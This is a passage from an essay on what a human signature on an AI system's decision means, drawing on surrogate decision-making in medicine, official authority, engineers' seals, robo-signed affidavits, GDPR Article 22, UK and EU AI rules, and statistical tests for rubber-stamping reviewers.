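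This is difficult in practice. A director who signs four new rules a year would need at least five years to collect 20 disagreements, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the system several times. Her later judgement must also be independent of the system, which it won't be if she has spent the year being persuaded by it. Enoch presumably knew his friend well enough to rule out that kind of influence, or at least to argue back.

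McGrath's definition suggests a more modest use of the system. Much of what looks like moral deference is impure, because the adviser knows relevant facts. For example, the system may have found that patients who have waited over a week deteriorate faster than their charts suggest. The director can accept this finding as she would a statistician's and check it against the hospital's records. She can then decide for herself how much waiting should count, because there is no record against which to check the system's answer to that question.

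If she defers on that part too, the two sides of the debate conflict less about her signature than they seem to. Enoch argues that she should defer when relying on her own judgment carries a greater risk of wronging someone. Hills cares about whether she sees why the rule is right, which Enoch's argument doesn't establish. A director who knows that she has always been too harsh on patients with poor prospects might be right to adopt a fairer colleague's weight, and in principle a system's, but she couldn't honestly say that she had judged the weight on its merits.

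### What she can sign for

An approver who defers to the system can genuinely approve her reliance on it. Relying on it is a decision with its own facts and alternatives, and she may be well placed to make it even if she can't judge the individual cases. The claims reviewer knows, or can find out, how often the system has been right, who audited it, and whether the audit covered claims like today's. If she would withdraw her trust should the record worsen, her approval of the reliance depends on evidence.

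A person who defers to an AI that judges better than she does can still authorize its use, endorse it, and certify facts about it. An investor can validly authorize an AI system to manage her savings because it has done better than she has, even if she can't explain any of its trades. The reviewer can endorse a policy of following the system on dental claims because she accepts the reason for it, which is that it leads to fewer wrong refusals. She can also certify that the system was audited, that the audited version is the one in use, and that she looked for unread letters. But she can't certify that the treatment in claim 412 is covered if she only checked that the system had marked it as covered.

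If the reviewer didn't examine a case, the log should read "accepted on the system's record, merits not examined" instead of "reviewed and approved", which would be false. A later reader could then see whom to ask. Most of her signatures are also redundant if she really decided to rely on the system for a certain kind of claim. She made that decision once, and signing 1,000 times adds nothing except on the claims where she looked for a reason not to rely on it. Her employer could record the decision once, with its scope and an expiry date, and ask her again whenever the vendor replaces the model, since the old model's track record may not hold for the new one.

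For the bed rule, the director would need grounds for reliance other than an accuracy score. She might rely on a system because it applies one rule to every patient, whereas tired staff would apply it inconsistently, or because its weights came from a body she has reason to respect. She can understand these reasons, explain them to a patient's son and reconsider them later. Signing because the system is "usually right" about how much waiting should matter is different, because nobody has been able to count how often it is right.

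## Approving decisions that fall on other people

A doctor approves an AI system's treatment plan, a caseworker approves its refusal of a housing application, and a judge approves the sentence it proposes. None of them will be subject to the decision they approve, and their consent can't waive the claims of the people who will. If their signatures have moral force, that force must come from something other than their own consent. The patient may have chosen someone to decide for her if she falls ill. A legislature may have given the caseworker or the judge power to use for a particular purpose. An engineer may have staked her licence on having checked the work.

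Even the affected person's own consent covers less than hospitals sometimes assume. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) compares a chatbot that screens patients for depression, which patients can decline to use, with software that scans every patient's record for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Patients usually can't opt out of the sepsis software. The paper argues that a hospital needs good evidence that either tool is safe, effective and fair, and that consent can't make up for missing evidence. A manager who approves the sepsis software is therefore responsible for how well it works, even if every patient has signed a form that mentions it.

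### Deciding for a patient who can't

Medicine has detailed rules for deciding on another person's behalf, because many patients are unconscious or confused when a choice comes up. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then decides for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the orthodox order of standards:

1. Follow the patient's known wishes, if she left an advance directive (an instruction for a time when she can't decide).
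2. Otherwise use substituted judgement, which means working out from her past choices and values what she would have decided.
3. If there is too little to go on, or she was never able to make such decisions, choose what is in her best interests.

Known wishes and substituted judgement take priority over the best-interests standard because they respect the patient's autonomy, while the best-interests standard is based on her welfare. Suppose a stroke leaves the singing teacher unable to understand the choice between two doses of radiation. If she once wrote that she would accept a shorter life to keep her voice, her doctors should give the lower dose. If she wrote nothing, her sister might infer the same preference from the teacher's forty years of singing. If nobody knows anything about her, the doctors might well pick the dose with the better survival rate.

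Philosophers dispute this order when a patient has lost the ability to decide but still enjoys her life. A woman who prized her intellect may have asked doctors not to prolong her life if she developed dementia, and may now be happy gardening and listening to music. Ronald Dworkin gives priority to her earlier wishes, because only her earlier self could act on her convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that if she still values something, such as her family, her present values should count even if she needs help acting on them. An AI system trained on her old emails would predict the answer she would have given before her dementia. A doctor who relied on it would be siding with Dworkin, perhaps without realising the question was disputed.

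### How well relatives predict

To test substituted judgement, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient, ask which treatments she would want, and have her surrogate guess her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reviews 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, in which surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found doctors even less accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a later review of dementia research, found a median accuracy of 71 percent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 percent.

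These percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96 percent of the surrogates answered correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

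People who predict what others would want seem to err partly because they consult their own preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships predicted that their partners would make much the same decisions about end-of-life treatment as they would themselves. It is less clear whether discussing treatment preferences helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, while some studies in Clayton and colleagues' review did. In one experiment with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

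Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance that she would be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. The researchers suspect that these scenarios were easier than most.

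Some bioethicists want to improve on that rule with AI. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the idea of a language model trained on one patient's writing and records. A related prototype by other researchers reached up to 70.6 percent accuracy. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can know what an incapacitated patient would have wanted if she left no clear record. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a patient's records contain evidence of her preferences, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the model can only produce a plausible guess. This objection is strong against relying on the model's answer but weaker against using the model to search the records, since a doctor has no time to read twenty years of email.

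If accuracy were the only reason for asking relatives what a patient would want, a one-line rule would already be a serious alternative. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* suggests that people may also value working through the question together. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using statistical predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should still determine how the decision is made. A sister may therefore keep her standing to decide even if she is sometimes wrong about what the patient would want. A doctor who has never met the patient lacks that standing and is probably a worse predictor too.

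### When the approver is a stranger

Someone who approves an AI's decision about an incapacitated stranger therefore has to do more than ask whether the proposal looks sensible to her. The medical standard that applies determines what she must find out.

| Standard | What the approver has to find out | How the AI's proposal could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Known wishes | Whether the patient left instructions, and whether they cover this situation | It may omit a directive that nobody scanned |
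| Substituted judgement | What this patient would have chosen, preferably from people who knew her | It may present the usual choice of similar patients as hers |
| Best interests | What would be good for her, including what she can still enjoy | It may count only what the developers measured, such as survival |

Under the first two standards, the approver's own view of a good life shouldn't determine her decision. She may think it foolish to risk death to keep a singing voice and still have to approve the lower dose. Her judgement plays a larger part under the best-interests standard, so she needs to say what she thought was good for the patient.

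The medical standards for surrogates don't apply to people who can speak for themselves. A housing applicant is usually a competent adult, so a caseworker who wants to know which flat he would prefer should ask him. The standards also don't cover what she should do if the flat he wants should go to another family. A surrogate acts for one person, but an official often has to be fair to several people whose interests conflict.

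### The authority of an office

An official has power over people who may never have chosen her. That power is justified by the purpose for which she was given it. A housing officer can refuse applications so that flats go to the families with the best claims to them, so she misuses that power if she refuses applications to reduce her workload.

English courts have applied this idea to officials who let others decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge overturned the refusal, since Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister and he had in effect handed it to a colleague. The agriculture minister presumably knew more about farmland, but that didn't give him the power to decide.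 A caseworker who refuses every application that her software marks "refuse" is in a similar position to the housing minister, even if the software is usually right.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), traders at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and analyse it first. But when the dispute returned to the court in 1941, the justices disapproved of questioning the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. The law can therefore require an official to consider the evidence while giving outsiders little opportunity to find out whether she did.

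Some official signatures require no judgement. A registrar who issues a marriage licence has to check that the papers are in order, and would exceed her powers if she refused because she thought the couple unsuited. If a legislature openly assigns a calculation to software and has a clerk record the result, the clerk acts within her authority when she signs without reconsidering it. Whether the hospital director may do the same depends on why the hospital requires her signature on the bed rule. If the purpose is to have someone weigh the rule before it is applied to patients, the authority she relies on does not cover signing it unread.

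### The engineer's seal

Engineering has a long-established way of holding people responsible for what they approve. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on her final drawings, and the Missouri statute *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes her personally responsible for their contents.

The best-known test of that responsibility followed the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on July 17, 1981, which killed 114 people and injured at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals described the cause in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). In the original design, steel rods from the ceiling supported each walkway separately. The steel company proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Daniel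 Duncan, the project engineer, told a technician that this was basically the same design, and apparently never did the calculations that would have shown otherwise.

A state commission held Jack Gillum, Duncan's supervisor, responsible for Duncan's failures because he had put his seal on the structural drawings. It also found Gillum himself grossly negligent for sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had. The licensing board revoked both engineers' licences, and the court upheld its decision. Under this standard, a signer doesn't have to check every detail herself, but she needs grounds for believing that a competent person did.

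The profession's own judgement was more divided. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007), the engineer who sealed the drawings argued that each person in the process was responsible for his own part. The society's conduct committee rejected this and recommended expelling him. Its board found him "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years. The two bodies disagreed about how much he was personally to blame, but neither accepted that he could share out the responsibility he took on by sealing the drawings.

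Engineers now use the term "responsible charge" for what an engineer must have done before she signs work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires her to take part from conception to completion, so reviewing documents after others have prepared them isn't enough. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires her to have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and at the end. The Alabama Administrative Code requires her to have made the technical decisions and exercised her own professional judgement. An approver who first sees an AI's proposal when it is ready to sign would meet none of these requirements.

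Review without supervision is sometimes enough. In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), an architect in a dispute over a $17,000 fee refused to seal his plans. The client hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, changed them and applied his own seal. The licensing board suspended him because he hadn't supervised the architect. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the board's decision, holding that the law made Bird responsible for the plans but didn't require him to supervise another licensed professional. The court suggested that the supervision rule was for unlicensed staff such as draftsmen. AI software is unlicensed, so by this reasoning it is more like a draftsman than an architect.

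NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics ruling, considers an engineer who used AI to draft a groundwater contamination report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journals, and the ethics board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. The board still criticised the engineer for sharing the client's private data and not including citations. The engineer reviewed the plans only briefly, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board ruled that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

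The ruling on the report seems to conflict with NSPE's own statement that later review isn't enough, since the software had written the draft before the engineer checked it. The likely explanation is that the engineer had also monitored the site for over a year, gathered the information and directed the drafting. The board compares the software to an intern, whose supervisor should set guidelines and constraints at the start, then challenge and understand the results. The hospital's director could similarly decide what the bed rule must achieve before asking a system to draft it.

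The comparison with engineering works best for certification. A building code specifies how strong a walkway must be, but the director has no code for how much a day of waiting should count.

### Affidavits that nobody checked

A sworn statement requires less of the signer than a seal does, but during the American mortgage crisis some signers didn't meet even that lower requirement. In many states, a lender that wanted to take a borrower's home had to prove the debt in court. It usually did so with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swore, from personal knowledge of the records, to what the borrower owed. In depositions around 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month and didn't personally verify much of what they contained. People called this practice "robo-signing". If Stephan had done nothing else for twenty-one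 eight-hour days a month, he would have had about a minute for each document.

In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Lenders often defended themselves by saying that the borrowers were behind on their payments. Many were, but Stephan had still sworn to knowledge he didn't have. The courts had accepted affidavits in place of a witness the borrower could question, so an affidavit nobody had checked removed a safeguard even when its figures were correct.

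Stephan's employer needed him to know that the records supported what he swore, not to have approved the loans or calculated the debts himself. The same standard suits a caseworker whose log entry reads "I have reviewed this application". She must have opened the application and compared it with the system's findings, but she needn't have designed the allocation policy. The entry "this is my decision" would imply something closer to responsible charge, because the applicant will assume that she used her own judgement and could have decided differently.

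### Whether a person must own the decision

According to the accounts of office, seal and affidavit, a signature is valuable mainly because it helps make decisions lawful and correct. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a human decision can matter even when an AI would reach the same one. In her abstract, she calls the lack of a human decision an injustice in some cases, but in the article she writes more cautiously of a risk of degrading human dignity.

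Susienka starts from what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. When a court sends a man to prison for life, he deserves to have someone grasp what the sentence means for his life, endorse it and tell him. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". She argues that AI can't do it because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. Judges and doctors also have duties to the particular people in front of them, and she thinks they fail in those duties if they merely report a system's output.

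Susienka thinks handing over such decisions also harms the people who used to make them. A judge who must apply a harsh law to one defendant after another has many chances to ask whether the law is right. If software applies it, that question may come up less often. She borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decline when citizens no longer feel their contribution matters.

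A person's signature on the AI's decision isn't enough for her. The signer must also endorse the decision and have some awareness of what it will do to the person who has to live with it. She doubts that overseers under pressure to conform would often override a system, and worries that they would mostly take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Her supporting claim that probability gives no information about any individual case is too strong. A human doctor's prognosis also depends on what happened to earlier patients, and a patient would be unwise to ignore it. A more plausible claim is that a decision should respond to facts about the person that the statistics omit. A system with access to more of those facts might do this better than an overworked judge. Her argument about recognition doesn't depend on the claim about probability, but it does rely on dignity. Rueda, Ausín and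 colleagues consider dignity an unsafe basis for an argument in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*.

### Accuracy, appeal and the empty signature

Someone facing eviction might reply that she would rather have the right decision than a solemn one. Susienka cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as a supporter of a right to a human decision, but Huq's article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) finds no general justification for one. Huq favours a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that earlier research found strong support among patients for statistical predictors, which is some evidence that affected people care about accuracy. But being willing to have software predict your treatment wishes is very different from wanting it to sentence you.

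Susienka accepts part of this reply. She grants that a person from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to prevent that choice. Her view is therefore most plausible if defendants can waive their right to a human judge. The waiver would have to be a real choice, which it would hardly be if the alternative to a machine's verdict today were waiting two years in jail for a human one.

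The right to appeal also allows for human recognition. Most people who want an appeal probably want somebody to listen to what went wrong. A housing office could let software make routine decisions and have a caseworker meet anyone who objects, with time to hear the case and the power to change the result. Susienka might still object that no person made the first refusal, which is a more serious complaint about a prison sentence than about a parking permit.

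Signing a refusal without reading it gives the applicant neither a careful decision nor recognition, and it can leave more mistakes uncorrected than open automation. Suppose that software wrongly refuses 50 housing applications. In one office, a hurried caseworker catches five of the mistakes and signs the other 45 refusals. She tells those applicants that she reviewed their cases, so only five appeal, and four succeed. The office corrects nine mistakes in total. Another office with 50 wrongful refusals tells applicants that software made the decision and invites them to see a caseworker. Twenty accept, and 18 of them get their refusals overturned.

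The figures are invented, and real ones could favour the hurried caseworker. Sick or frightened people may never appeal, and she helps a few of them without their having to ask. But the office could keep her quick check and stop calling it a review. It could state in the letter that software made the decision and that a caseworker briefly checked it for obvious errors.

When the two arrangements correct the same number of mistakes, the signature given without reading wrongs people more. Both arrangements deny people the recognition Susienka describes, but the signature also leads them to believe they received it. It may discourage them from appealing, and if they do complain, they will probably blame the caseworker before the people who chose the software and set her workload.

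### Deciding for a public

A judge can take responsibility for a sentence, and a doctor can take responsibility for a treatment plan. It is harder for anyone to take responsibility for the bed rule, because it applies to everyone in the area who may need intensive care, and they disagree about what is fair. Some would save as many lives as possible. Others would give priority to those who have waited longest, or have patients with similar chances draw lots. Thoughtful people can disagree about this even when they know all the survival figures. Even if the director thinks carefully before endorsing one view, her endorsement gives people who disagree no new reason to accept it.

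Counting preferences doesn't always settle which rule to use either. Suppose a third of the public ranks a survival rule first, waiting time second and a lottery third. Another third ranks waiting time first, then the lottery, then survival. The rest rank the lottery first, then survival, then waiting time. Two thirds prefer survival to waiting time, two thirds prefer waiting time to the lottery, and two thirds prefer the lottery to survival. Every rule loses to another by two to one, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the winner. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it would arise even if a system had measured everyone's preferences perfectly.

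A popular rule can also be unjust. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who objected to using a vast online survey to decide whom self-driving cars should spare. He pointed out that a preference for killing one person rather than another doesn't become moral because millions of people share it. Dewey wanted the public to help form the values that govern them, which involves giving reasons and sometimes changing one's mind, and a survey leaves that out.

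Norman Daniels and James Sabin argued in *Limits to Health Care* (1997) that people who disagree about rationing can still accept a decision as legitimate if the institution publishes its reasons, uses reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, lets people challenge the decision and revises it in light of new arguments, and has some means of enforcing these conditions. Critics have asked who decides which reasons are relevant. A hospital could meet the conditions on paper by consulting only people who already agree with it, so the mix of patients, staff and residents who take part matters a good deal.

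The AI system could still help by showing how many people would die under each rule and who would wait longest, and by listing the value choices in its own draft, including any options its developers left out. A public that let the system choose the weights would need a way to take that power back. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She takes this as a sign of mistrust in politics, and a poll answer is weaker than a vote on a definite proposal.

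If a legitimate body chooses the bed rule, the director can put it into force by signing it, provided her office gives her that power. She can sign without endorsing the rule, even if she argued against it. Her entry in the log should record which body chose the rule, the reasons it gave and the date when it will reconsider them, so that a patient's family knows where to take an objection.

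## Legal and statistical tests of an approval

A patient's family can find the director's name in the hospital's log, but the log doesn't show whether she thought about the bed rule before she signed. Regulators face the same problem on a larger scale. Under several laws, an organisation's duties depend on whether a person took a real part in a decision, so someone has to define "a real part" and look for evidence of it.

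### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Article 22 makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Under official guidance, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "confirm" after the software has decided. In its 2019 summary of the British and European guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

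The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving unfavourable information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (wording reported by the law firm Michalsons) to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

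The judgment is useful because its test depends on what settled the outcome, not on who signed last. But "draws strongly" could describe a lender whose staff follow the score without opening the files, or one whose staff read every file and find the score convincing. The difference mattered less to OQ, who wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, which even a careful lender couldn't have told her.

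### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires people applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets a minister decide by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

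The Act also allows more automation than before. An organisation may let software make a significant decision alone if the organisation informs the person affected and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removes people's right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions that don't use such data.

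The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. The rules do not apply to their decisions if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if the officer never uses it.

The ICO's draft guidance is more demanding. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), expects a reviewer to consider the relevant data and assess the decision while she can still change it, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. She must review every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record how she was involved. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

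The draft doesn't count designing a system as involvement in its decisions, because the design comes long before any decision about a particular person. The director signs the bed rule before the software has ranked anybody, so her signature probably wouldn't count as involvement in the decision about any one patient, however carefully she read the rule. The draft does treat some simple rules, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, as decisions that a human has already made. But the bed rule relies on the software to evaluate each patient's chances, so a doctor would have to consider each ranking before it took effect.

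### Article 14 and its start dates

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. These systems must let overseers understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of this requirement.

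Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since flawed recommendations misled even the doctors trained in AI in the diagnostic trial.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each checker would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 4 percent, but if the second checker copies the first, the figure stays at 20 percent.

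None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment were originally due to start in August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and insurance, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The EU has also been negotiating amendments to the GDPR, which were not yet law when the law firm White & Case described them in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

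### What the legal tests leave out

The laws and guidance cover some conditions for a genuine approval much better than others.

| Source | Understanding | Time | Alternatives | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidance on Article 22 | Competence to weigh up and interpret the recommendation | No stated requirement | No stated requirement | Authority to go against the recommendation |
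| ICO's draft guidance | Training in the system's logic and limits, and use of the relevant data | Review before the decision takes effect, but no minimum length | No stated requirement | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Article 14 | Ability to grasp the system's limits and interpret its output | No stated requirement | Only the option of not using the system or its output | Ability to override, reverse or stop |

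The gap under "time" is understandable, because it would be hard to set a minimum that suited both a parking permit and a prison sentence. A regulator could still argue that nobody can weigh up a medical file in ten seconds, but would have to argue it case by case.

The gap under "alternatives" is more serious for value choices. The director may have full authority to change the bed rule and still never consider a lottery, because the developers left it out. The tests also barely cover what happens to people who refuse. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to give overseers the "necessary support", which could include protection from a manager who punishes overrides, depending on how courts read it.

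These tests don't check whether the approver agrees with the values behind the decision, or whether she had the right to choose them for other people. An overseer could meet every requirement in the table and still think the weight on waiting time is badly wrong. This omission may be acceptable in a law about safety and data protection, but a hospital can't cite its compliance as proof that anyone endorsed the rule.

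### The incentive to add a token human

An organisation that involves people meaningfully in each decision is not subject to the rules on automated decisions. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, says that employers may choose between real involvement and open automation with safeguards. The choice is fair if both sides can tell which option the employer chose, but a token reviewer looks much like a real one from outside and costs far less.

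Suppose a company has 10,000 job applications. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours. If the company instead automated the decisions openly and 5 percent of applicants contested the result, handling the challenges at half an hour each would take 250 hours. Having someone click "confirm" after five seconds on each application would take 14 hours. This fastest arrangement is also the worst for applicants, because nobody reviews their applications or tells them that they can object.

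The ICO found something similar in real companies, though it didn't accuse them of planning it. Most of the employers it engaged with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were often making them. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but he concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. The manager's review was therefore meaningful for only some candidates, and an audit of only the successful applications would have missed the problem.

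The UK's new law may slightly weaken the incentive to add a token signature, since employers can now automate openly in more cases. The incentive remains for health data, where a hospital may still want a doctor's name beside the software's ranking. A simpler remedy would be to let people contest any significant decision, whether or not a person signed it, because organisations would then gain much less from a token signature.

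### What an approval rate can show

A regulator who suspects rubber-stamping will probably start with the logs. A 97 percent approval rate wouldn't prove rubber-stamping by itself, because most of the system's proposals may have been sound. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a better test. Decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

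A more useful measure is how much more likely the reviewer is to refuse a bad proposal than a good one. Suppose two reviewers each see 100,000 proposals, of which 1 percent are bad, and each refuses 3 percent of the good ones. The weak reviewer refuses 13.6 percent of the bad ones, and the strong reviewer refuses 90 percent.

| | Weak approver | Strong approver |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals refused | 136 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
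| Good proposals refused | 2,970 of 99,000 | 2,970 of 99,000 |
| Overall approval rate | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| Share of approved proposals that are bad | 0.89% | 0.10% |

The weak approver's yes lowers the chance that a proposal is bad from 1 percent to about 0.89 percent, while the strong approver's yes lowers it to about 0.1 percent. But their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, so a regulator who saw only those rates could hardly tell the two approvers apart.

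The general rule is:

**odds of bad after approval = odds of bad before × (share of bad proposals approved / share of good proposals approved)**

For the weak approver, the fraction is 86.4 / 97, or about 0.89, so her approval barely changes the odds. For the strong approver, it is 10 / 97, or about 0.10.

The weak approver's two rates come from different groups of people. Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands, while users of its coding agent turned down 3 percent of all commands, good and bad. The calculation therefore shows what an approval would be worth at those rates, but it doesn't describe any real approver.

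A regulator needs both refusal rates, not just the ratio between them. The strong approver is 30 times as likely to refuse a bad proposal as a good one. Someone who refuses 0.3 percent of bad proposals and 0.01 percent of good ones has the same ratio, but she approves nearly everything, so the chance that a proposal she approves is bad stays at almost exactly 1 percent.

### Planted errors and other checks

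Calculating these rates requires knowing which proposals were bad. In ordinary work this can take years to find out, and many mistakes are never discovered. Testers can avoid the wait by planting errors, because they already know those proposals are wrong. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 90 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 percent. Planting more errors narrows this range but makes the test less like the job. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. So a reviewer who sees planted errors every hour may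 be far more alert than she would be without them.

Organisations can also make the test easy by planting only absurd errors, and staff can learn to spot the fakes by their odd patient numbers or warn one another. A reviewer can score 100 percent by refusing everything, so the test has to include sound proposals as well. If software fails to remove a planted error after someone approves it, the test may harm a real person.

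Time logs are a less expensive test. They can show that an approval was too quick for anyone to have read the file, but not that a slow one involved any reading. If the employer expects two minutes per case, the reviewer can leave the file open for two minutes without reading it. Slowing down for unusual cases is harder to fake, because she would have to read a case to know that it was unusual.

In medicine, teach-back means asking a patient to explain the treatment in her own words. An employer could similarly ask an approver what a decision will do and who will be worse off because of it. But the approver can pass by repeating the on-screen summary or having a language model write the answer. Answers about a new case are harder to fake. For example, the employer could ask whether days in another hospital's queue should count towards a patient's wait.

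Requests for reasons can draw stock answers such as "agree with the assessment", and people can also sincerely give reasons for views they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), participants marked how far they agreed with moral statements on a paper form that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first marked. A well-written reason in a log therefore doesn't show that the approver held it when she signed.

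### When there is no error to plant

A tester can plant a wrong survival figure in the bed rule, because the hospital's records show the right one. But no record shows the right weight on waiting time. If the tester plants a weight of one percentage point a day, which she thinks is too low, and the director approves it, the director has only disagreed with her. The tester can still plant a weight that nobody intended, such as one that moves patients down the list the longer they wait. Catching it would show that the director was reading, but would reveal little about how she judges closer questions.

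One replacement is to check whether her answers stay the same when only the wording changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The safer programme was chosen by 72 percent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 percent when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

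The director could judge similar pairs of statements, spaced a few weeks apart. One is that each day of waiting counts as two percentage points of survival. The other is that a patient whose chance of survival is nine points lower should get the bed if he has waited five days longer. The second follows from the first, since five days count as ten points. If she accepts the general statement and rejects the example, she hasn't settled what she thinks.

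Consistency isn't enough, because a director who approves everything is consistent. The test also needs pairs that differ in something the director says is important. With 20 pairs of each kind, an attentive director might change her answer on two of the reworded pairs and 16 of the pairs with a real difference. A director who approves everything would change it on none, and one who clicks at random would change it on about ten of each.

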